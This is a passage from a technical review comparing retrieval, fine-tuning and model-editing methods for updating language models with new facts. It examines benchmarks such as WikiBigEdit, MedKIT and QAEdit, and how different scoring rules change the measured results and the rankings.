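Testing facts the model already knows can change a ranking as well as inflate the scores. In an invented example, method A teaches 80% of the unknown facts but damages the model, so that it keeps only 70% of the known ones, while method B teaches 50% and damages nothing. If all the facts are new, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. If the model already knows 60% of them, A scores 74% and B scores 80%.

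Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested the same methods on old and new material. The old material was QASC, a set of science questions with eight possible answers each, which the models may have seen in training. The new material was over 10,000 questions about events of 2024, with four possible answers each. All three models had about 7 billion parameters and training data that ended before those events. Without any update, they scored between 34% and 46% across QASC subjects, where guessing gives 12.5%, and between 28% and 33% on the 2024 events, where guessing gives 25%.

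Retrieval added about 30 points on QASC and 38 to 43 points on the 2024 events. Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also differ in subject, difficulty and number of answer options. The methods ranked in the same order on both tests. On the 2024 events, fine-tuning on questions with answers scored 81% to 88%, retrieval 65% to 75%, and further pretraining 32% to 39%.

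Fine-tuning's lead over retrieval conflicts with the results in EvoWiki, where training on questions and answers brought only small gains. Yang and colleagues trained the model on four-option multiple-choice questions about the same events as the test, so it practised both the format and the content of the test. They gave the retrieval system three worked examples in the prompt but did not train it.

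### Dated facts and why they expire

The usual remedy is to use only facts that changed after the model's cutoff. In *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 9,422 news items and new Wikipedia entries, with pictures, from 2024 onwards. They tested two models from 2023, first without any update. One of them, LLaVA-v1.5, answered 4.9% of the questions correctly before any update, 18.0% after full fine-tuning and 40.7% with the best form of retrieval. Facts from 2024 onwards are new to models from 2023, but testing these models can't show how well current ones learn.

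*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used recent models and 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. It excluded changes announced before 1 February, because a model may have read about an appointment before it took effect. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without searching. Models can evidently guess some changes, so a date alone doesn't guarantee a starting score of zero, and a study still has to test the base model.

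One of their facts closely resembles the Acme example. Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. When asked in August whether Chriss held the post, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly answered that he did. In a test on 50 outdated claims about sport, the open model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the right page itself and none when the page was in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 even with the page in its prompt. Models therefore differ in how often they keep to an old answer, and a test on wholly new facts wouldn't measure this.

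Benchmarks built on dated facts become outdated in two ways. First, later models learn the facts in training. Zheng and colleagues point this out about MQuAKE-T, whose changes date from 2021 to 2023 and include replacing Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the United Kingdom's leader. Second, the facts can change again. If Acme replaces Berg next year, a benchmark that still lists "Tom Berg" as the answer will mark a correct answer as wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore designed EvoWiki so that a program can rebuild it from newer versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia. This keeps the questions current, but scores from different editions can't be compared directly because they are based on different facts.

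Zheng and colleagues try to avoid both problems with ParallelEvents, which describes fictional elections, disasters and sporting events between 2030 and 2035. No current model can have been trained on news of these events, and few of the events contradict well-known facts. After 542 new facts, prompt-based methods such as IKE averaged 63.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. Four retrieval methods developed for invented facts averaged 17.1%, mostly because the models declined to answer. One of the four, GWalk, had scored 72% on direct questions about invented edits in another benchmark. The drop suggests that success on invented facts may not transfer even to other fictional ones. ParallelEvents could also stop being new to later models if its published texts end up in their training data. It is a better test of adding knowledge than of replacing answers a model has already learned well.

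### Which results carry over

| Study | What it compares | Real or invented | Form | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Editing and stored facts in the prompt | Invented | Single facts | Replaced |
| Tang and colleagues | Retrieval and continual learning | Real | Wikipedia pages | Unchanged, replaced and absent, scored separately |
| Abonizio and colleagues | Retrieval and continual learning | Real | News articles | Mostly absent |
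| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval and continual learning | Real | Science sentences; descriptions of events | Mostly absent for the events |
| Jiang and colleagues | Retrieval and fine-tuning | Real | Summaries with pictures | Mostly absent |

The best-supported general result is that retrieval beats plain further pretraining when a question needs only one fact and the collection contains the answer. It held in EvoWiki for all three kinds of facts, and the news study also supports it. For questions that combine several facts, EvoWiki's results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, so neither can be treated as general.

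ROME and MEMIT would probably also collapse after hundreds of successive edits if the facts were real rather than invented. He and colleagues found that ROME's changes to the weights accumulate with each edit, and there is no obvious reason this would stop if the edits were true. But tests on invented facts may overstate the damage that an edit does to related knowledge, because a real change such as Berg's appointment contradicts far less of what the model has learned than Britain moving to Oceania would.

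EvoWiki's 24-point gap between wholly new facts and replaced ones shows that a good score on the first doesn't carry over to the second. SCR's success with single sentences also doesn't carry over to searching documents that still name Ruiz.

The findings that prompting beats editing and that retrieval beats continual learning don't show that retrieval is best overall, because "retrieval" means picking one clean sentence in the first comparison and searching whole pages in the second. They also don't show whether editing or continual learning works better. He and colleagues did test AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and it averaged less than 4% on every model and dataset. However, they trained it on one bare fact at a time, and Abonizio and colleagues found that training works much better when the model sees the same news in many different wordings.

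## What each method is given to work from

The form in which a method receives a new fact can matter as much as the method itself. The clearest example comes from two benchmarks with the same first author, Lukas Thede. Retrieval beat every other method by a wide margin on WikiBigEdit (2025) but gained very little on MedKIT (2026), where fine-tuning gained the most overall.

WikiBigEdit and MedKIT gave retrieval different material to search. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval searched a store of questions and answers, and the other methods learned from the same pairs. In MedKIT, retrieval searched the abstracts of medical papers, while the other methods almost certainly received the answers directly. In the Acme example, a store like WikiBigEdit's would contain "Who is the chief executive of Acme? Tom Berg". A collection like MedKIT's would contain the press release of 3 March, among thousands of similar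 announcements from other companies.

### WikiBigEdit: searching a store of answers

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. A program picked out the triples that were new or had changed and removed ambiguous ones, and GPT-3.5 turned each remaining triple into a question with a short answer. This produced 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time steps, which range from about 27,000 to about 122,000 pairs each. The study used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

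Further questions test whether a model can use the facts in other forms, and slides by Thede and colleagues give some examples. The update question "Who is the sibling of Lady Zhurong?", whose answer is Dailai Dongzhu, is rephrased as "Who is Lady Zhurong's sibling?". Persona questions imitate a character such as a detective, a caveman or a pirate, and one begins "Arrr! Who be the scallywag". Two-step questions join two changed facts and leave out the link between them. To give the country of citizenship of Lady Zhurong's sibling, a model must first work out who the sibling is.

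For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored every question-answer pair with an embedding of its question. For each test question, the system found the two stored questions with the most similar embeddings and put them, with their answers, into the prompt. For continual learning, they trained LoRA adapters on the same pairs, going through each time step's pairs ten times. One version continued training from step to step. The other merged the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each step, in proportions of 0.25 and 0.75.

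These are the averages over the five models, in per cent, computed from the paper's results for each model:

| Method | Update | Rephrased | Persona | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| LoRA without merging | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |

The paper's text gives lower figures for retrieval, 78.64% on rephrased questions and 66.16% on persona questions, and doesn't explain the difference. Retrieval scores highest with either set of figures. The editing methods did worse than LoRA. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates, and WISE's accuracy fell back to the base model's.

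Retrieval scores 97% on the update questions, but these are a weak test of search because each one is identical to a question in the store. The two embeddings are therefore identical, and the search can hardly miss. For rephrased and persona questions, the system has to find a stored question that is only similar, and accuracy falls by 13 and 25 points respectively. Some of that loss occurs because the prompt includes only a few retrieved pairs. When Thede and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 1 to 100 on a subset of the data, accuracy rose with the number of pairs on rephrased questions but stayed the same on update questions.

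Two-step questions were much harder for retrieval. It gained 8.5 points on them, about the same as merged LoRA's 7.3. The search found the first of the two facts less than half the time, the second even less often, and both for only about 10% of questions. A likely reason is that the user's question leaves out the name that links the two facts. For example, a user might ask for the nationality of Acme's chief executive, when the stored question about nationality mentions only Tom Berg. Search wasn't the only problem, because even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than with the first fact alone.

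### MedKIT: searching research abstracts

MedKIT's facts come from HemOnc.org, a reference site on cancer treatment whose curators record how pairs of treatments compared in clinical trials. In one record, the drug combination FULV is listed as inferior to another, IFL, for colon cancer after initial treatment, as measured by disease-free survival. Thede and colleagues turned 6,196 such comparisons into updates and tested five models on the 283 from 2025 onward. The models have 4 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them are adapted to medicine.

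Each update has five kinds of question. The paper's own names for the last four are lexical, relational, compositional and operational.

- The update question names two treatments, a condition, a clinical setting and an outcome. The model must answer "superior", "inferior" or "no difference".
- Paraphrased questions ask for the same thing in other words.
- The reversed question swaps the two treatments, so "inferior" becomes "superior".
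- The open comparison supplies the same details and asks for a free-text summary of how the treatments compare.
- The recommendation gives only the condition and the setting, and asks for a treatment plan. It mentions neither treatment.

GPT-4o scored answers to the two open-ended kinds of question from 1 to 5 for consistency with the trial result, and Thede and colleagues rescaled the scores to 0–1. Before any update, the models averaged 35% on the update question, 41% on paraphrases and 40% on reversed questions, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On the open-ended questions, where a plausible wrong answer earns partial credit, they averaged 0.67 for comparisons and 0.47 for recommendations.

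Retrieval searched a collection of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, covering the papers behind HemOnc's records. The collection started with all the evidence from before 2025. The benchmark draws on 4,098 studies, so the search had to pick three abstracts from roughly 4,000.

The next table shows each method's average gain across the five models, computed from the paper's full results. Gains are in percentage points, with the rescaled scores treated as percentages. The last two rows are oracle conditions, in which the prompt already contained the right evidence.

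| Method | Update | Paraphrased | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −58.8 | −21.2 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| WISE | +14.5 | +7.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| IKE | +50.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | +38.6 | +20.0 | −3.1 | −0.7 |
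| O-LoRA | +62.6 | +50.3 | +24.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| BM25 | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Dense search | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Oracle: right abstract | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 |
| Oracle: trial's conclusion | +59.6 | +53.2 | +16.1 | +19.7 | +33.6 |

In the full results, which are used here, the three continual-learning methods (LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR) average +59.4 on the update question, +46.6 on paraphrases and +24.1 on reversed questions. The paper's text gives smaller averages of +49, +36 and +19, with no explanation for the difference. On open comparisons, the three methods average −1.9, but about +2 without one model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

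Thede and colleagues also tested agentic search. It found the right evidence more often than a single search did, but they report that it was little better at answering the questions.

### What the trained methods saw

The MedKIT paper does not explicitly state what text the LoRA methods trained on. Several details suggest that they trained on the update question together with its correct label, such as "inferior". Thede and colleagues describe training targets consisting of the label's tokens, and they compare the score on the update question to accuracy on a training set. They also tried preference training with the correct label as the preferred answer. However, one sentence presents the abstracts as support for weight-based methods as well as for retrieval, which is evidence against this interpretation.

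The results make it very unlikely that the models were fine-tuned on abstracts alone. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on the update questions by 59 points, from 35% to about 94%. With the right abstract in the prompt, they answered only about 63% correctly, so training on abstracts alone would have had to teach them far more than they could get from reading the abstracts. With the trial's conclusion in the prompt, they answered about 95% correctly, almost the same as after fine-tuning.

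The editing methods need a prompt and a target answer, so they must have been given the labels too. Three of the methods given labels gained almost the same amount on the update question, though they work in very different ways. MEMOIR gained 60.1 points, stating the conclusion in the prompt gained 59.6, and fine-tuning gained 59.4. Methods that worked from abstracts gained 28 points at most.

Among methods that didn't break the model, the form of the input predicts the score on the update question better than the method's family does. However, a label doesn't guarantee success, as AlphaEdit and WISE show.

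### Equal information

To answer a question from a press release, someone has to find the release, interpret it and match the result to the question. Methods work from equal information if they all start at the same step, even if the text they receive differs. For example, ROME can take a triple and LoRA a question with its answer, provided that both come from the same interpretation of the release and retrieval can search that interpretation too.

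WikiBigEdit meets this condition because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and answers once and every method used them. MedKIT's main comparison does not meet it. HemOnc's curators read the trial reports and decided which treatment did better. Thede and colleagues then mapped those verdicts to three labels and chose one outcome where a trial reported several. The trained and edited models received the result. The retrieval systems had to find the report and repeat this work, using a model of 4 or 8 billion parameters as the reader.

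That reading is difficult because about 93% of the abstracts contain statistics on the treatments, which a model has to convert into one of the three labels for a particular outcome. It also has to keep track of which treatment the question names first. In some of the agentic search failures that Thede and colleagues examined, the model had the right abstract but still couldn't map the trial's result onto the comparison in the question.

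The same imbalance affects Yang and colleagues' result on the events of 2024, because fine-tuning used questions with answers, while retrieval used only descriptions of the events.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

MedKIT's extra experiments make it possible to estimate how much retrieval lost at each step. Recall@3, the share of questions for which the right abstract was among the first three results, was 0.40 for BM25 and 0.27 for dense search on the update question. Suppose that the wrong abstracts neither help nor hurt. The expected gain is then

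recall@3 × gain with the right abstract in the prompt.

For BM25 on the update question, this gives 0.40 × 27.6 = 11.0 points. The actual gain was 11.2, so the two steps together account almost exactly for BM25's poor result.

Better search alone could not have closed the gap, because even a perfect search engine would have raised the gain only to 27.6 points, 32 points behind fine-tuning. Better reading alone would also have fallen short. If BM25 had searched for the trials' conclusions and found them as often as it found the abstracts, it would have gained about 0.40 × 59.6 = 24 points.

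Thede and colleagues call search the main bottleneck. They base this partly on a comparison in which they gave the right evidence to Llama-3.1-8B and to Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic. On the questions with fixed answers, the gap between the two models was smaller than the loss from imperfect search, so a stronger model would help less than better search. The comparison doesn't show how much either model would gain from having the curators' verdict.

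Which step looks like the bigger bottleneck also depends on the order in which they are fixed. Perfect search adds 16 points to BM25's actual result, and replacing abstracts with conclusions then adds another 32. In the reverse order, the conclusions add about 13 points and perfect search adds 36.

In another experiment, Thede and colleagues started with an empty collection and added only the new abstracts as they arrived, which kept thousands of older ones out of the search. Recall and accuracy on the update question both improved substantially. The older abstracts had therefore seriously interfered with retrieval, even though most of them were not outdated versions of the same facts. The main experiments left out comparisons on which trials had disagreed, so a wrong abstract usually described a different trial, such as one on the same cancer at another stage or one comparing one of the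 two treatments with a third.

For retrieval, the number of stored items matters less than how closely they resemble each other and the question. WikiBigEdit's store grew to around half a million entries, more than a hundred times the size of MedKIT's collection, but retrieval still answered most rephrased questions correctly because they closely resemble the stored ones.

### Where search doesn't explain the failure

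The calculation that worked well for the update question fails on three of the other four kinds of question. The table shows the calculation for BM25, with gains in percentage points.

| Question | Recall@3 | Gain with the right abstract | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 0.40 | +27.6 | +11.0 | +11.2 |
| Paraphrased | 0.49 | +19.0 | +9.3 | −0.6 |
| Reversed | 0.40 | +23.4 | +9.4 | 0.0 |
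| Open comparison | 0.32 | +18.8 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| Recommendation | 0.00 | +39.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

In Thede and colleagues' recall figures, BM25 found the right abstract more often for paraphrases (0.49) than for the update question (0.40). Dense search also did better on paraphrases (0.33 against 0.27), but produced no gains on either. These recall figures contradict the paper's explanation that the lack of progress on paraphrases is due to search being very sensitive to wording.

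On reversed questions, the accuracy of Qwen-3-4B changed by 0.0 points with each of BM25, dense search and IKE. Wrong abstracts may mislead the models and cancel the benefit of the right one, but it would be strange for the two effects to cancel so precisely. Putting three abstracts into a prompt would normally change at least some answers. The same pattern would appear if the retrieved text had reached the model only on the update question, although Thede and colleagues did measure recall on every kind of question. Checking a log of the prompts would settle this. Until then, the unchanged results on other kinds of question are weak evidence about retrieval in general.

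IKE's results raise the same doubt, because it works much as WikiBigEdit's retrieval does. The two gained about the same on the update questions, 50.8 and 51.7 points, but on paraphrases WikiBigEdit's retrieval gained 41 points and IKE lost 0.6. IKE had at most 283 test updates to search, and the paraphrases name the same treatments as the originals, so finding the right edit should have been easy. Unequal information can't explain this difference, because both methods had the answers.

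The recommendation question names no treatments, and several trials may fit the same condition and setting, so BM25 never found the right abstract and dense search found it 3% of the time. In the oracle conditions, the evidence given to the model names the two treatments used in scoring and shows which did better. Naming the two treatments may account for part of the 34 to 40 points gained. Fine-tuned models were not given these names when asked the question, and their scores hardly changed.

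### What the answer in the prompt can and can't do

Giving a method the trial's conclusion, which is a ready-made answer, helps more than giving it the abstract on some questions and less on others. The conclusion raised accuracy on the update question by 32 points more than the abstract did, but on reversed questions it raised accuracy by 16.1 points, compared with 23.4 for the abstract. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the conclusion lowered accuracy on reversed questions by 4.7 points, while the abstract raised it by 21.7.

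Copying would produce this result. If the prompt says that FULV is inferior to IFL, a model can answer the update question by repeating "inferior", but that word is wrong when the question is reversed to ask how IFL compares with FULV. A model that always copied the label would get reversed questions right only when the label was "no difference", as it is for 43% of updates in the whole benchmark. With the conclusion in the prompt, the models averaged about 56% on reversed questions, so they did a little more than copy. An abstract offers no single word to copy, and with the right abstract in the prompt, accuracy was between 60% and 63% on update, paraphrased and reversed questions.

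Fine-tuned models scored about 64% on reversed questions, as well as models given the right abstract and better than models given the conclusion. This is fairly strong evidence that training stored something about how the treatments relate, not just a link between one question and one word. But fine-tuning brought no gain on open-ended comparisons, where both oracle conditions raised scores by about 19 points. Thede and colleagues write in one place that even oracle evidence brings no strong gains on open-ended tasks, but their full results show gains of 19 to 40 points.

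The best method therefore depends on the type of question, even when search is perfect, and a single ranking of the families would hide this. With the right abstract in the prompt, retrieval would trail fine-tuning on update questions and paraphrases, tie with it on reversed questions, and lead by about 20 points on open comparisons and 40 on recommendations.

### How much of the reversal this explains

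On WikiBigEdit's update questions, retrieval gained 51.7 points and fine-tuning with merged LoRA gained 17.9, so retrieval led by about 34. On MedKIT's update questions, fine-tuning gained 59.4 points and retrieval with BM25 gained 11.2, so fine-tuning led by about 48. That is an 82-point shift toward fine-tuning, about half of it because retrieval gained less on MedKIT and the other half because fine-tuning gained more.

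Unequal information is a good explanation for retrieval's large deficit on MedKIT. With the trial's conclusion in the prompt, retrieval would have gained about 60 points, as much as fine-tuning. The two methods would then have tied, but retrieval still wouldn't have had the 34-point lead it had on WikiBigEdit.

Fine-tuning was given questions and answers in both studies, so its rise must have other causes. MedKIT had 283 updates and WikiBigEdit around half a million, and training on later updates can erase earlier ones. MedKIT's update questions have only three possible answers, while the answer in WikiBigEdit can be any name or place. The studies also used different base models and training settings.

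In the MedKIT paper, Thede and colleagues also ran SEEKR on questions from WikiBigEdit with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B. It gained 41.9 points on the update questions, compared with 67.5 on MedKIT with the same two models. MedKIT's questions therefore seem easier for fine-tuning, although the scoring differed and the number of updates may have too. The experiment also included GRACE, MEMIT and MEMOIR, but none of the retrieval methods from MedKIT's main comparison, so it can't show whether the ranking would have reversed again. Running BM25 or dense search on both sets of questions, with the answers in the collection, would have tested the contradiction most directly.

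### Does supplying the answer remove retrieval's real task?

One objection to equal information is that it makes the test unrealistic for retrieval, which exists to find things in documents that nobody has prepared. If researchers store the answer to every test question, or put the answer straight into the prompt, they test a task that no real system performs. A company that adds the press release about Berg to its collection doesn't know which questions customers will ask. On this view, MedKIT is the realistic benchmark, and its low scores for retrieval reflect how it performs in practice.

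The objection is right about the oracle conditions, because a 60-point gain with the conclusion in the prompt doesn't predict how a retrieval system will perform. It also applies to WikiBigEdit's 97% result, because the search only had to find an exact copy of the question.

But preparing the answers also removes the real task from the other methods. A company that fine-tunes a model also starts with the press release, and somebody has to turn it into a question and answer for the training set. Once that text exists, the company can add it to the retrieval store with almost no extra work. MedKIT's main comparison provides the prepared answer to one side only, which is less realistic than providing it to both or to neither.

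Methods can also be given equal information without an oracle. A retrieval system can search a store of prepared answers, as it did in WikiBigEdit, and reworded questions then test the search. The system scored 13 points lower on rephrased questions and 25 points lower on persona questions than on exact matches, so a real search task remained. However, with prepared answers the system doesn't have to read long documents. To test that reading fairly, researchers would have to give the documents to every method.

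The table shows what each condition measures, with the gain on MedKIT's update question where there is one.

| Condition | What the score measures | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Search over abstracts (BM25) | Finding the document, reading it and answering | +11.2 |
| Right abstract in the prompt | Reading the document and answering | +27.6 |
| Search over prepared answers (IKE) | Finding a prepared answer and using it | +50.8 |
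| Trial's conclusion in the prompt | Using a prepared answer | +59.6 |
| Training on questions and labels | Storing a prepared answer and recalling it | +59.4 |
| Training on abstracts | Learning from the document and recalling it | Not tested |

Each of these is legitimate to measure, but subtracting one row from another doesn't isolate the difference between methods. Fine-tuning scores 48 points higher than BM25, but the fine-tuned model recalls a prepared answer, while the system using BM25 has to find and read a document. The scores for fine-tuning and for putting the conclusion in the prompt differ by only 0.2 points, but only the fine-tuned model has to recall the answer.

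The missing row, for models trained on the same abstracts that retrieval searched, would help most to settle the dispute between the two benchmarks. Both methods would then have to derive answers from trial reports. Fine-tuning would probably lose much of its lead, since in Abonizio and colleagues' experiments with news articles it came close to retrieval only with many rewritten versions of each article. A program could rewrite MedKIT's abstracts in the same way and pass the results to every method, including editing, so that any mistakes in the rewriting would affect them all.

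## What counts as a successful update

Even if every method learns the same facts from the same information, researchers still need a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. The rules in use differ so much that an updated model can pass under one and fail under another, and the choice of rule can also change how the methods rank.

### Five ways to mark one answer

Suppose a method has just updated a model with Acme's news, and a tester asks who the company's chief executive is. The model answers, "Ana Ruiz, who took over from Tom Berg in March." The answer contains the right name but is false. For simplicity, suppose each word of a name is one token. As the first word of its answer, the model gives "Ana" a probability of 0.40 and "Tom" 0.30. After "Ana" it gives "Ruiz" 0.60, and after "Tom" it gives "Berg" 0.90.

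- Probability comparison multiplies the probabilities of each answer's tokens and checks whether the new answer beats the old one. "Tom Berg" gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and "Ana Ruiz" gets 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the update passes.
- Token accuracy under teacher forcing goes through the correct answer one token at a time. At each position, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks whether the model's most probable next token is also correct. The model prefers "Ana" to "Tom", which is an error, but once the tester supplies "Tom", it continues with "Berg". The score is 50%.
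- Exact match lets the model write freely and accepts only "Tom Berg", so the update fails.
- String containment also lets the model write freely, but accepts any answer with "Tom Berg" somewhere in it, so the update passes.
- A model judge is another language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response is right. A competent judge will fail this one.

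The table adds two more invented answers. It assumes that in both cases the model gives "Tom Berg" a higher probability than "Ana Ruiz".

| Rule | "Ana Ruiz, who took over from Tom Berg in March." | "Tom Berg Tom Berg Tom Berg" | "Mr Berg has held the post since 3 March." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Token accuracy, teacher forcing | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail |
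| String containment | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Model judge | Fail | Depends on its instructions | Pass |

### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

CounterFact uses probability comparison. To find out whether this choice matters, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* marked the same updated models in three ways. It tested MEMIT, LoRA, an in-context editor that puts all the new facts in the prompt, and a context retriever that puts in only the four most similar to the question. The paper calls all four "editors", but between them they resemble all three families. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact after 16 edits at once, in per cent:

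| Rule | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context editor | Context retriever | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| Token accuracy, teacher forcing | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| String containment | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

The scores combine questions about edited facts with questions about facts that should stay the same, which is probably why the unedited model reaches 61.4% in the first row. MEMIT ranks first by probability comparison, third by string containment and last by token accuracy. Its ranks are the same on GPT-2 XL, the other model. Both models are small and old, so the choice of metric may have a larger or smaller effect on current models.

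Probability comparison favours parameter editing because it measures almost exactly what these methods optimise. MEMIT searches for a change that makes the new answer more probable, and to pass the test, that answer only has to become more probable than the old one. It can do this and still be less probable than many other words, in which case the model won't write it. The test also requires an old answer, so it can't score wholly new facts, such as who leads Acme's first research laboratory.

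The number of edits made at once also changed the ranking. The study tried 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048 edits. On zsRE with GPT-J, the in-context editor was the best of the four methods at 64 edits, with 77.1%, but the worst at 2,048, with 50.2%, because facts that don't fit in the prompt are lost. MEMIT stayed between 72% and 74% throughout. A study that tests only one batch size can therefore make either method look better.

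### Supplying the correct earlier words

Most editing research has relied on teacher forcing. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* tabulates how earlier papers tested 12 methods, including ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, WISE, GRACE and IKE. Only ICE, an in-context method, had its accuracy measured on text the model wrote itself. The papers tested seven methods on sequential edits and two on follow-on questions, such as reversed or multi-step ones. No paper tested events described in several connected statements, or models trained to reason at length before answering.

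*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the usual marking had inflated the results. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used each method to correct a model's wrong answers. Every edit started from the original model, so edits couldn't interfere with each other. Under the usual marking, editing methods scored about 96%. When Llama-2-7B-chat wrote its own answers and a model judge marked them, six methods averaged 38.5%.

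The new questions explain little of this drop. Averaged over three models, scores fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, but they also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the marking separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results, arranged in order, show which changes lowered the scores. FT-M, in the first column, fine-tunes the model on the tokens of the new answer.

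| Marking | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy, teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Token accuracy, model's own text cut to the correct answer's length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Judge, same cut text | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge, full text | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Judge, full text, with an instruction before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

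Removing the supplied tokens lowered the score by an average of only 4 points, and replacing token accuracy with a judge lowered it by another 2.5. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 61. Teacher forcing normally hides this last problem because checking ends with the last token of the correct answer. However, how much each change lowers the score depends on the prompt. With a short instruction to answer the question in place throughout, removing the supplied tokens lowered the score by 19 points and letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 20.

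Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another correctly gave 1 April as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The editing methods probably cause this, because an edit that makes "Tom Berg" more probable after a question doesn't teach the model to stop there. The judge was instructed to count both repetition and false statements as errors. But a reader still learns who won the prize when the name is repeated, so part of the 61-point loss comes from repetitive answers that contain nothing false.

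GRACE has a different problem. It matches a question by its hidden state, and even a short instruction before the question changes that state. With the instruction, GRACE scored 41.2% under teacher forcing but only 3.6% when the model had to write the same number of tokens itself. The difference probably comes from the later parts of names, which a model that has learned nothing from the edit can often predict once the tester has supplied the first words, such as "Wilhelm Conrad".

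Teacher forcing therefore inflates the scores of all methods that train on a fixed question and answer, especially memory-based editing. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, GRACE came second of five methods under the usual scoring, with 99.9%, and last under the realistic scoring, with 1.8%. Yang and colleagues didn't test in-context methods, so we can't tell from their results how far retrieval's score would have fallen. Some later work uses stricter scoring. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) object that teacher forcing reveals the beginning of the answer and its length, and they test their own editing method on text that the model writes unaided.

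### Looking for the right name in the answer

When a model writes free text, the easiest way to mark its answer is to check whether it contains the right string. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* compared this check with human judgements of whether the model's first answer to the question was correct, using 200 examples. In 150 of them, the right string first appeared in the second half of at least one editor's 64-token output, where accidental matches are most likely.

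String containment rarely rejected a correct answer when the model could write at least ten tokens, but false passes became more common once answers grew beyond about 30 tokens. In one case, the model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was Rome. It wrote about his career in the Italian parliament and passed only because it later said he was born in Rome. In another, the model correctly named lithium as the main mineral in lithium batteries, but "Lithium" didn't count as a match because of the capital L. The answer passed a sentence later, when "lithium" appeared in lower case.

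The context retriever gained more from longer answers than the in-context editor did, because of a higher rate of false passes, according to the human check. It is unclear why that rate was higher, but string containment is risky for retrieval in general. If a retrieved article mentions both Ruiz and Berg, a model that repeats most of it will pass even if its answer is wrong. Exact match probably has the opposite bias, favouring a model fine-tuned to reply with a bare name over one that reads an article and answers in a full sentence.

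On RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit, the scoring rule determined whether editing appeared to help. By string containment, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% and beat all four editing methods. By token accuracy, it came last with 35.3%, while the editing methods scored between 50.2% and 62.6%. An unedited model can score well because the benchmark includes questions about facts that the edited model should not forget, and the unedited model gets all of these right by design.

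String rules also miss retractions. In one example from *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited reasoning model began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. String containment would pass this answer because it includes "Dagobert", even though the model went on to retract that name.

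MedKIT's scoring has a small gap of the same kind. When a response is longer than one label, the scoring program accepts it if it contains exactly one of the three labels and that label is correct. "Not superior" would therefore count as "superior". The model is told to give only the label, so such cases should be rare.

### Using another model as the judge

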